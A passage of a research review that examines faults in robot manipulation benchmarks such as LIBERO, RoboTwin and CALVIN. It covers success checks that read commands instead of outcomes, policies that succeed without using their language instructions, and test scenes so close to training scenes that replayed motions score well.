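Many of RoboTwin's faults come from checking a command instead of its result. The check decides whether the robot has released an object by reading the last command sent to the gripper. In one test, the robot was holding a computer mouse 21 centimetres above its stand when it received the command to open its gripper. The check passed before the fingers had moved, and the episode ended. The same shortcut can also fail good runs, for example when a policy opens the gripper far enough to release a cup but not as far as the check requires.

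When an episode ends at the first success, a state that holds only for a moment can count as correct. On RoboTwin, three badly stacked blocks could pass just before they fell. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes the same convention in LIBERO, which tests the goal after every control step and stops as soon as it holds. ALFRED checks the room only at the end of the episode, so a momentary success is not enough.

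Some of these early passes would have succeeded anyway. Song and colleagues continued ten test runs in which the robot had passed while still holding the object, and in all ten the object ended up in the right place. Their repaired checks require success to last for one second, which is also a choice about what counts as success. This requirement accounts for 15 of the 50 successes that the policy π0.5 lost on RoboTwin.

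Other faults depend on what the programmer considered part of the task. Chen and colleagues found that a policy could pass RoboTwin's bottle-disposal task by knocking a bottle off the table so that it rolled into the bin, although the instruction was to pick it up. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that one LIBERO instruction names the left moka pot while the check tests the other one, and that this mismatch caused nine of the tested agent's recorded failures.

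### Is a fixed rule good enough?

A fixed rule takes very little computation, gives the same result each time it scores the same recording, and applies equally to every entrant. A model that watches the run and judges it could replace the rule, but such models are not yet reliable enough. Song and colleagues cite a test in which the best one had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Their repairs changed far fewer verdicts than such a judge would get wrong, so replacing the original checks with it would probably make scores less accurate.

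The faults also left the order of the policies unchanged on all three suites. This supports using the existing checks for broad comparisons, but less so for comparing policies with similar scores or examining single tasks. On RoboTwin's bell-ringing task, the simulator could report contact across a gap of up to two centimetres. After the repair, LingBot-VA kept all of its successes, X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, and π0.5 lost all of its successes. The same rule had applied to all three, but it favoured policies that stopped just above the bell.

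Even when a scoring rule has no bugs, an arbitrary threshold can determine which policy scores higher. Chen and colleagues varied how far off-centre a scanner could be and still pass in a scanning task. With a tolerance of 25 millimetres, the full policy scored 31% and a faster version scored 36%. At 50 millimetres, the full policy led by 58% to 50%. The instruction gives no tolerance, so neither result is the correct one.

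The low cost of a fixed rule is also a reason to repair it. Song and colleagues' audit cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task on average, and researchers can apply a corrected check to old runs if their recordings are complete enough. If the instruction specifies how to do a task, the check can cover the method too. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) combines the final state with a record of physical events for tasks that involve counting or a required cause, and stores partial completion separately from full success. Such a rule is still automatic and the same for all entrants, but its designers have to decide which parts of the method matter, and a wrong choice would fail good runs.

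## Robot manipulation scores reached without understanding language

A robot policy that puts a bowl on a plate and passes a correct success check may not have used the instruction, because the objects on the table already indicated the task. Agents in Room-to-Room and EmbodiedQA could often do without the camera image, whereas in robot manipulation the input that policies can do without is more often the instruction.

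### How much an instruction can add

Suppose that a cabinet appears in a robot's training data only in demonstrations of opening it. A policy that opens every cabinet it sees then fits the data as well as one that reads the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on what an instruction can contribute:

I(*a*; ℓ | *v*) = H(ℓ | *v*) − H(ℓ | *a*, *v*) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*)

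Here *a* is the demonstrated action, ℓ is the instruction and *v* is what the cameras show. H(ℓ | *v*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which instruction applies once the scene is known, and H(ℓ | *a*, *v*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known too. The difference, *I*, is the information that the action and instruction share beyond what the scene provides. Because H(ℓ | *a*, *v*) cannot be negative, the difference *I* cannot exceed H(ℓ | *v*).

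If every scene comes with only one instruction, the conditional entropy H(ℓ | *v*) is zero, and the instruction adds no information beyond the scene. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A number from one to ten can supply the same information as a sentence, given a ten-entry table of what to do for each number.

A limit of zero means that a policy loses nothing in training by ignoring language, but it may still come to rely on the instruction, and some VLAs evidently do. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a limit of zero prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction.

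### Which LIBERO suites need the instruction

Most LIBERO papers report scores on four ten-task suites, which differ sharply in this respect. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) lists the differences, based on the files that define each task.

- **Goal.** All ten tasks share one scene and one set of objects. Only the required end state differs.
- **Spatial.** Every task is to put a black bowl on a plate. The scene has two identical bowls, and each task has its own starting arrangement.
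- **Object.** Each task has its own scene, and the robot always has to put one object in a basket.
- **Long.** The ten tasks use nine scenes, so only one scene has two possible tasks.

This design suits LIBERO's original purpose of studying lifelong learning, which Liu and colleagues could do even if the scene revealed the task.

A policy that receives no instruction can learn at most one task per scene. If it attempts one task per episode, that limit sets a ceiling on its score. The table compares the ceiling with results from Lian and colleagues, who trained a VLA on all four suites and hid the instruction in both training and testing.

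| Suite | Missing information (bits) | Ceiling without instruction (%) | VLA without instruction (%) | Same VLA with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 100 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 0 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Goal | 3.32 | 10 | 9.8 | 97.4 |
| Long | 0.2 | 90 | 86.0 | 92.0 |

The results follow the ceilings closely. On Long, a policy as skilled as the full VLA would score about 83% if it always chose the same task in the shared scene, so the missing instruction seems not to have lowered the score outside that scene. Spatial is the only suite where the instruction helped even though the scene already identified the task. The instruction may have made it easier to tell which of the two bowls to pick up.

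*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same sharp drop on Goal with a much smaller policy, which scored 95.8% with language and 9.2% without it.

The ceilings average 75% over the four suites. Current VLAs average well over 90%, so they must at least be telling the ten Goal instructions apart, though this doesn't show that they understand them.

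### A task number in place of the text

Jiang and colleagues tested how far a policy could get by telling the tasks apart and nothing more. Their probe has 0.09 billion parameters and works as follows:

1. They take DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on ordinary pictures, and add a small network that outputs arm movements.
2. They number the ten instructions in a suite and give each number its own list of values. These values start out random, so they carry no meaning from any language model.
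3. They train the network on the suite's standard demonstrations. It receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the arm's own position readings, and the values for the current task.
4. At test time, a program looks up the number of the episode's instruction and passes on the corresponding values. The network never receives any text.

They ran 50 trials per task under the official rules and adapted the same design to the other robot-arm suites. In the table, CALVIN scores are the average number of instructions completed in a chain of five, and the other scores are success rates in percent. The middle column shows a widely cited VLA for each benchmark. For LIBERO, this is the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA.

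| Benchmark | Probe | Widely cited VLA | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4 | 53.7 | 98.8 |
| CALVIN, trained and tested on one desk | 3.12 | 2.83 | 4.52 |
| CALVIN, tested on a new desk | 3.24 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
| CALVIN, trained on all four desks | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.80 |
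| SimplerEnv | 0.0 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| RoboCasa | 18.8 | 49.6 | 79.2 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4 | 72.8 | 95.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | 59.4 | 72.8 | 96.1 |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe scores within a point of the best reported result. These scores come from the best of several saved versions, which averaged 97.6% across the suites, but the final versions still averaged 95.1%.

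The Goal result is the most informative because the scene doesn't indicate which task to perform. A policy without any instruction scores about 10%, and one given a task number scores 98.8%. The suite therefore requires a policy to receive information that identifies the task, but not to understand a sentence. The probe could not respond to an eleventh instruction, and it could respond to a reworded one only if someone first matched it to a task number.

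A fair objection is that the probe is given the task's identity, when in a home, identifying the task would be the language part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues reply that LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed public list, so any entrant could use the same lookup without breaking the rules. They also trained a separate probe for each suite, which reduces the choice to ten tasks. This is common practice for LIBERO, and a single probe for all 40 tasks would need only 5.32 bits to identify the task.

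### Why a low probe score does not clear a benchmark

Jiang and colleagues take the probe's lower scores on SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 as a sign that these benchmarks lack this shortcut. But the probe is small as well as language-free, so it may have scored lower for reasons unrelated to language.

On RoboCasa, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, so the networks needed neither an instruction nor a task number. Their average score of 18.8% therefore reflects how hard the movements are to learn from 50 demonstrations and to repeat with new objects. Lian and colleagues tested a larger model on a different set of 24 RoboCasa tasks, in which a humanoid robot works at a table. The model succeeded in 44.7% of episodes without instructions and 47.8% with them, so most of its score did not depend on language.

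The overall gap was small, but the effect of removing instructions varied by type of task. On six tasks that end with closing a door or drawer, the model scored 54.0% without instructions and 50.3% with them. On four tasks where the object starts on a plate, it scored 42.0% without instructions and 58.5% with them.

RoboTwin 2.0 shows the same pattern. The probe scored about 60%, far below the best policies. But Chen, Yang and colleagues' compact policy scores about 75%, and its success rate rose slightly when they removed the instruction. They conclude that the scenes already identify the task. The suite's random backgrounds and lighting make control harder but do not make the instruction more necessary.

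The probe used on SimplerEnv did receive language input. Its training data consists of real-world recordings with no small fixed set of instructions, so Jiang and colleagues gave the network a pretrained model's embedding of the text. The probe's score of 0% probably reflects the difficulty of moving from real images to simulated ones. Lian and colleagues provide the better comparison. Their model also scored close to zero without instructions, but 55.2% with them, so the instructions do seem to matter on this benchmark.

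On CALVIN, an artifact lowered the probe's scores. The benchmark cuts its recordings into short labelled segments, many of which start partway through a movement. A segment labelled as lifting a block may begin with the gripper already above it, so a network that receives only a task number doesn't learn from that segment how to approach the block. Jiang and colleagues think this explains why the probe unexpectedly did worse when trained and tested on the same desk than when tested on a new one.

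### Missing, masked and shuffled words

The experiments so far show what a benchmark requires. Researchers test what a trained VLA does with its instruction by changing the instruction and keeping the scene the same. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with π0 and its successor π0.5 in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*. Each table cell gives the success rate, in percent, for π0 and then π0.5.

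| Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8 / 95.4 | 98.8 / 98.4 | 95.8 / 97.2 | 85.2 / 89.6 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 88.6 / 95.2 | 97.6 / 99.0 | 91.4 / 95.0 | 87.6 / 92.6 |
| Words in random order | 83.0 / 96.4 | 97.4 / 98.8 | 91.6 / 94.8 | 85.4 / 90.8 |
| 40% of words masked | 15.2 / 87.2 | 75.0 / 90.8 | 33.0 / 67.6 | 46.8 / 85.2 |
| 80% of words masked | 0.8 / 60.0 | 13.6 / 63.2 | 5.4 / 24.6 | 11.4 / 74.0 |
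| "Do something" | 29.2 / 47.8 | 43.4 / 56.2 | 2.2 / 10.8 | 30.2 / 72.8 |
| Blank | 29.8 / 65.0 | 41.2 / 51.8 | 4.6 / 11.4 | 25.2 / 72.0 |

π0's scores with the original instructions are identical to its published scores, so Zhan and colleagues may have copied them rather than rerun the test. Small differences between these scores and π0's scores in the other conditions mean little.

With a blank instruction, π0.5 still succeeds in 72.0% of Long episodes, where it can recognize the task from the scene, but in only 11.4% of Goal episodes.

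Yet without an instruction, π0 loses more than half of its successes on Object, where the scene fully identifies the task, so it had come to rely on an instruction it did not need. A blank instruction, like a blank image, can also disrupt a policy simply because it is unfamiliar. On Spatial, π0 scores 29.8% with no words and 0.8% with 80% of the words masked, although the masked sentence contains more information. The drop in score when words are removed therefore does not measure how much a policy understood. Lian and colleagues' VLA, which was trained without instructions, better shows what a policy can do from the scene alone.

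Changing the word order made almost no difference to π0.5's performance, even on Goal. The model could be treating each instruction as an unordered set of familiar words, which is enough to identify one of ten tasks. But a person could also work out "stove the on bowl the put", so the test does not distinguish recognition from understanding. The test would be more revealing if the suite contained pairs such as "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the plate on the bowl", where word order determines the task.

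### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar words

A policy that uses words only as task labels should succeed on the training sentences and close variants, but fail when the same request is put in different words. Zhan and colleagues tested this on Goal by having ChatGPT rewrite the instructions in several ways. For "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", one version describes the bottle as a sealed container for pouring "grape-based drinks" and the cabinet as standing storage furniture. Given descriptions like these, π0 succeeded in 7.4% of episodes and π0.5 in 30.4%.

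π0.5 scored higher than π0 under milder changes to the instruction. When the instruction began with an irrelevant phrase about getting a steady hold, π0 fell to 55.8%, while π0.5 still reached 93.2%. When the rewritten instruction mentioned irrelevant objects, such as drawers that might be open or closed, π0 scored 42.4% and π0.5 scored 68.6%.

The idea that a policy uses instructions only as lookup labels fits π0 fairly well. It fits π0.5 less well, because π0.5 handled many of these sentences and a strict lookup would have no entry for most of them. The descriptions are also strange enough that a policy could fail on them and still have some understanding of "wine bottle".

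Translation gives similar results. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages and tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9% in English to between 6.4% and 15.2% in the other languages, and π0.5 fell from 97.6% to between 11.4% and 16.8%. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6% in French and 97.8% in Spanish, compared with 98.4% in English.

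OpenVLA-OFT scored high on Object in French by relying on the scene, so that score does not show that the model understands French. On Goal, it scored 15.2% in French, close to the 10% achievable without any instruction. The drop on Goal shows that what the model learned about the English sentences did not carry over to French, but it does not show how well the model understands English.

New combinations of familiar objects test a policy's understanding of English more directly. Zhan and colleagues removed two of the ten Goal tasks from training but kept their objects in other tasks. They trained π0.5 on the remaining tasks and then briefly on the two removed ones. It succeeded in 27% of episodes on those two tasks after ten steps of this extra training, and in 91% after 1,000 steps. The policy evidently needed practice on each new combination and could not perform it just by recombining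 words from its earlier training. Part of the difficulty may have been learning new movements, though, since a policy can understand a request and still be unable to carry it out.

### When the instruction and the scene disagree

A policy that succeeds without an instruction may still follow one when given it. To test whether a policy ignores language, researchers have to ask for something other than what the scene suggests. Xie and Alanwar (2026) swapped instructions in this way in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* One type of robot policy followed the instruction in 97% of trials in a scene where only the words identify the task, but in 0% of trials in scenes where the layout identifies it.

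The 97% result shows that this type of model can use language. It learned to use the instruction where training required it and to ignore it where the layout was enough. In the same episodes where the first model never followed the instruction, a second model, π0.5, completed the new task 28% of the time, presumably did the scene's usual task 30% of the time, and completed neither in the remaining 42%. It was still somewhat sensitive to the instruction, but often not enough to carry it out.

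Policies can also ignore a redundant visual signal. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag that identified the task to every training image, but the policy never learned to use it because the instruction already identified the task. Whether a policy relies on a signal seems to depend on whether it can already use that signal when training begins, as well as on whether the signal is informative.

A policy can fail a swapped task even when it follows the instruction, for example by reaching for the right object and then dropping it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that distinguishes such failures from ignoring the instruction. It gives policies other feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO layouts and records whether the gripper touches the named object, even if the attempt then fails.

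### What the proposed remedies changed

Lian and colleagues propose LangForce, a training method meant to make the model's actions depend on the instruction. During training, the model processes each example twice. In one pass, the part that prepares the action can use only the images, and in the other it can also use the instruction. The method rewards actions that reveal more about the instruction than the images alone do. At test time, only the pass with the instruction runs.

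The method raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, from 47.8% to 52.6% on the RoboCasa tasks, and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO Goal. When a real robot arm had to pick out one of four vegetables, the method succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model.

Part of these gains may come from more effective training in general rather than better use of language. On the four RoboCasa tasks where the object starts on a plate, removing the instruction lowered the ordinary model's score by 16.5 points, more than in any other group, yet LangForce gained nothing on these tasks. It gained 8.0 points on five tasks where the object starts on a tray, although the ordinary model had scored higher on those tasks without instructions than with them.

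Lian and colleagues also measured how predictable the instructions are from the images. They had each model assign probabilities to the correct instruction for 40,000 samples from LIBERO Goal. The average surprise per token (a word or part of a word) was 8.51 nats for the ordinary model and 9.47 for LangForce (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They take the lower figure to mean that the ordinary model is overconfident when it guesses the task from the scene.

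LangForce's higher loss is weak evidence that it is suitably uncertain about the task, because it may just be worse at producing this kind of sentence. With ten equally likely instructions, an ideal predictor would have a total loss of at most 2.30 nats over the whole sentence. Both models had several times that loss on a single token, so both were very poor at predicting the instructions. The vision-only score of 9.8% on Goal is much clearer evidence that the scene does not reveal the task there.

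Zhan and colleagues train the policy on many rewordings of each instruction. At test time, they run it with and without the instruction and amplify the difference between the two outputs. Together, these changes raised π0's average success on the rewritten Goal instructions from 45.1% to 65.5% and π0.5's from 75.6% to 78.7%, but π0.5's score on the roundabout descriptions stayed at about 30%.

They also count higher scores with blank instructions as greater robustness, but these scores mean that the policy has become better at guessing the task from the scene. For π0.5, the average with no instruction rose from 50.1% to 70.3%, with Object going from 51.8% to 99.4% while Goal stayed near 10%. The gain came from the test-time measure, which by itself raised the average to 70.5%, while training on rewordings by itself lowered it to 46.2%. It is unclear how the measure did this, because it works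 by exaggerating the difference between two runs, and with a blank instruction the two runs should be the same. In a home, a robot that hears nothing, or only "do something", should usually wait or ask, but the benchmark counts it as a success if the robot carries out the intended task anyway.

Dong and colleagues found that language affects a few steps of an episode much more than the rest, which makes sense because an arm already moving towards the stove is largely set on its course. To improve performance on translated instructions, they shift the model's internal state at those few steps towards states recorded under English instructions. They report substantially better results, but the method steers the policy back to tasks it learned in English and does not teach it to follow new requests.

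Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental solution and recommend collecting demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks. Xie and Alanwar's experiments suggest that adding some such scenes is not enough. When they trained a single policy on both kinds of scene, it followed the swapped instruction in 98% of trials where the instruction was needed to identify the task, but still in 0% of trials where the layout alone was enough. A policy may have to see several different instructions in each kind of scene before it learns to follow them there.

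## Test scenes that repeat the training scenes

A robot arm can put a milk carton in a basket without locating the carton if the carton starts within about a centimetre of the same spot in every demonstration and test episode, and the gripper opens a little wider than the carton. Once the scene or the instruction has identified the task, the policy can replay one learned motion that reaches for that spot and closes the gripper.

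Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that LIBERO's standard test rewards this. Each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as a training task, and only the starting state differs slightly. They write *p*₀ for the distribution of starting states in training and *p*₀′ for the distribution in testing, and describe the protocol as

d_TV(*p*₀, *p*₀′) ≤ ε, with ε much smaller than 1

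Here d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Replay works only because this distance is small and the range of starting positions is narrow. A small distance is not a fault in itself. If training and testing both placed the carton anywhere on the table, the distance would be zero, but no single motion would work for every position.

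### New positions and new tasks in LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO changes LIBERO's tasks in ways meant to leave them feasible:

- **Objects.** The same kinds of object appear in new colours, textures or sizes.
- **Positions.** The objects start in other regions of the scene.
- **Instructions.** Each instruction has three rewordings, such as "grab" for "pick up". A separate test keeps the scene but assigns a new task, built from actions and objects in the training data.
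- **Surroundings.** The task moves to another of LIBERO's five built-in environments.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. Each cell gives their success rates in percent, in that order.

| Change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 / 97 / 98 | 99 / 98 / 98 | 98 / 92 / 97 | 94 / 82 / 93 |
| Objects restyled | 98 / 95 / 97 | 99 / 94 / 98 | 97 / 94 / 97 | 91 / 79 / 92 |
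| Instruction reworded | 97 / 97 / 97 | 98 / 97 / 96 | 98 / 93 / 97 | 96 / 82 / 93 |
| New surroundings | 89 / 67 / 46 | 0 / 30 / 73 | 97 / 40 / 46 | 85 / 27 / 46 |
| New positions | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 17 | 0 / 0 / 38 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| New task | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

These averages are calculated from the individual task scores, because a few of the printed averages do not match those scores. For example, Zhou and colleagues print an average of 81% for OpenVLA on Long with restyled objects, but the ten task scores average 91%. The model they call OpenVLA is probably OpenVLA-OFT, since the original OpenVLA scored far lower on Long.

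Restyled objects and reworded instructions made almost no difference, while new positions cut the success rates of two of the three models to about zero. π0.5 still succeeded in some episodes, nearly all of them on a few tasks. On Goal, it succeeded in 88% to 98% of episodes on four tasks and in none on the other six. A policy that looked for the object and sometimes missed would more likely have middling scores on most tasks. The pattern suggests that the learned motion still worked for some of the new positions and not for others, although some of the new arrangements may also have been harder.

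Example runs support the same conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the policy made the same motion and tried to pick up the soup. It also followed nearly the same path when they moved the target or removed it.

The moves were large by LIBERO's standards, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as small. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 failed beyond 0.4. The units are probably metres, which would make those distances 20 and 40 centimetres. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, by Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, reports that an object's starting positions in LIBERO's own test episodes span about five centimetres or less on average in every suite.

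The scores for new tasks are weaker evidence of memorization because the audit by Chen, Zhou and colleagues showed that faulty tasks caused many of the failures, especially on Spatial.

New surroundings affected each model differently, and the averages again combine very high and very low scores. On Goal, π0 still put the bowl on the stove in 98% of episodes but never turned the stove on. OpenVLA scored 97% on Goal and 0% on Object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how different the new surroundings are and how much a model relies on the ones it has memorized.

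### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies seven things: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and the amount of image noise. The first version (2025) gives these success rates, in percent, for the original OpenVLA and for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Change | OpenVLA, all suites | OFT, all suites | OFT, Spatial | OFT, Object | OFT, Goal | OFT, Long |
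|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 88.3 | 38.9 | 62.0 | 38.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 38.2 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 99.0 | 53.2 | 87.0 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 98.3 | 73.7 | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 96.3 | 72.3 | 75.2 | 63.5 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 93.9 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 76.9 |
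| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 | 84.0 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 66.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT had the most trouble when the arm started in a different pose. Replay would explain this, since LIBERO policies usually output small movements relative to the arm's current position, and repeating them from a different start leaves the arm in the wrong place. Rewording the instructions hurt performance most on Goal, the one suite where a policy cannot infer the task from the scene, and hardly at all on Object.

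When the object layout changed, OpenVLA-OFT kept a success rate of 74.2% in LIBERO-Plus, but what is probably the same model fell to zero in LIBERO-PRO. The two benchmarks must move objects by different amounts or in different ways, so neither figure is a general measure of how well the model handles new positions.

Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a policy that scores 98.2% on standard LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 scores about two points lower. When the starting pose is changed, the new policy scores 96.2%, compared with 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. The largest drops on LIBERO-Plus are therefore more typical of 2025 policies than of the best current ones.

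### More varied demonstrations in LIBERO-X

The policies tested in LIBERO-PRO had learned from LIBERO's narrow demonstrations, so they had little chance to learn anything broader. *LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, changed the training data along with the test. People wearing virtual-reality headsets steered the simulated arm through 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene has six tasks on average, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO, and many tasks depend on a detail such as which bowl is the largest or which book is on the left.

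The test has five levels, each of which keeps the changes from the level before:

1. small shifts in the objects' positions;
2. larger shifts;
3. a rearranged scene, for instance with the target and another object swapped;
4. new colours, textures and sizes, unfamiliar objects, and lookalikes;
5. reworded instructions.

Wang and colleagues trained five models on the new demonstrations and ran each test task ten times. They trained a second copy of OpenVLA-OFT on the data released with LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates in percent.

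| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 43.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| X-VLA | 30.1 | 22.6 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The five models trained on the new data had their largest average drop, 12.7 points, at level 3, when the objects' arrangement changed. This agrees with LIBERO-PRO's result for new positions. Unfamiliar objects were also hard. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 7.2% of episodes with unfamiliar objects and 28.9% of those with lookalikes.

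However, the five models averaged only 39.4% at level 1, where the scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so much of the difficulty must come from something other than the changes. LIBERO-X has only about four demonstrations per task (2,520 / 600), while LIBERO has 50. Its time limit is also tight, at 1.1 times the average time a person took, and success rates kept rising until the limit reached about 1.3 times that average. The gap between 95% on LIBERO and 65% or less on LIBERO-X therefore doesn't measure how much memorization inflates LIBERO scores.

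Wang and colleagues attribute the near-zero result for the LIBERO-Plus data to a lack of variety. The data's more than 20,000 demonstrations reuse the arm movements from LIBERO under new visual conditions. But the comparison also changes the tasks. A policy trained on LIBERO's movements has not been trained to do many of the things LIBERO-X requires, even if its training data varied the lighting and backgrounds.

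### Changes inside the training range

Jiang and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus cannot show overfitting to a benchmark. The changed scenes in both benchmarks lie outside the range of the training data, so a fall in the score may only mean that the policy generalizes weakly. The reason for the fall affects what needs fixing, though it may not matter to someone who wants a robot for a real kitchen. A policy that generalizes weakly needs better training, but if policies have come to fit a test that covers a small part of their training range, the test needs to be wider.

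To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues changed only things that already varied in training. On CALVIN's three training desks, the coloured blocks start anywhere within a range, but in the official test on the fourth desk they always start in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the training range and kept everything else the same.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of five, official positions | New positions | Drop, with 95% interval | Chains fully completed |
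|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.16) | 70.9% → 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 (0.62 to 0.87) | 43.1% → 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 (0.37 to 0.62) | 20.9% → 14.5% |

All three policies did clearly worse, although the new positions were of a kind they had trained on. Jiang and colleagues add that the later policies dropped more, which could mean that researchers have gradually tuned policies to the test. But the later policies also had higher original scores, and the three drops are similar as a share of those scores: 25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo.

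The official positions may also be easy ones, with the blocks well apart and within comfortable reach. Then even a policy that had never been tuned to the test would score lower with the blocks placed elsewhere. Testing a controller that is given the blocks' true positions would show how much harder the new arrangements are. Either way, the official score overstates performance across the training range.

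Jiang and colleagues tested policies on a SimplerEnv task in which the arm stacks a green block on a yellow one. The official test has 24 starting arrangements, and they ran each 12 times for a baseline of 288 episodes per policy. They then made three separate changes: asking for the yellow block on the green one, starting the blocks on top of other blocks, and sampling new positions for the blocks and the arm. The table gives success rates in percent.

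| Policy | Official test | Colours reversed | On support blocks | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7 | 53.1 | 31.3 | 55.6 |
| Dexbotic | 44.8 | 47.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| CogACT | 20.8 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 10.8 |

The two stronger policies did clearly worse only when the blocks started on supports, and the two weaker ones only under the other two changes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the single fixed camera makes a block's height hard to judge, so policies may learn to act as if every block sits on the table. Their 95% interval for X-VLA's drop when blocks start on supports is 20 to 36 points, which is probably a little too narrow because they treat repeated runs of the same 24 arrangements as independent.

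The training data supports the claim that reversed colours are within range. Of its 53,192 real-world demonstrations, 41 place green on yellow and 30 place yellow on green. The evidence that support blocks are within range is less direct. Jiang and colleagues count 282 demonstrations that mention a "tower", but this doesn't show how often the block to be moved started on top of another. X-VLA's large drop may therefore be partly due to weak generalization.

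### A narrow range or memorized test episodes

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can overfit a benchmark. In distribution overfitting, the policy suits the narrow range from which the test episodes come. In sample overfitting, it suits the particular episodes in the official test file, which could happen if researchers kept choosing whichever version of a policy scored best on them.

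New episodes from the same source can expose overfitting to the original sample. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO's generator to draw new starting states and ran each of three policies for 10,000 episodes.

| Policy | Official states (%) | Fresh states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial Forcing | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| SimVLA | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 |

Every score changed by less than one percentage point, and the differences are small enough to be chance. On CALVIN, new chains of instructions changed the average number of completed tasks by at most 0.11, compared with drops of 0.50 to 1.03 when the blocks moved. So memorized test episodes do not explain the high scores on LIBERO. A policy that replays one motion per task would also pass new episodes drawn from the same narrow range.

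In the LIBERO-Object suite, that range is even narrower than the designers specified. Each task's definition file specifies a square, five centimetres on a side, in which the target object should start. Allada and colleagues compared these squares with the 50 starting states supplied for each task. In six of the ten tasks, the target always starts at a single point, and in the other four its positions span less than two centimetres. The other three LIBERO suites use their full specified regions. The ten LIBERO-Object targets also share just two places on the table, about 22 centimetres apart, with five tasks at each.

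Allada and colleagues measure this concentration with a placement radius, the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions:

*R* = min over *c* of max over *s* of ‖*x*(*s*) − *c*‖

Here *x*(*s*) is the object's position in starting state *s*, and *c* is any fixed point on the table. If *R* is one centimetre, some fixed point is within one centimetre of the object in every starting state. For the object that distinguishes each task, *R* averages 0.30 centimetres in Object, 1.48 in Goal, 2.15 in Spatial and 3.10 in Long. Anyone can compute *R* from the supplied files before training a policy.

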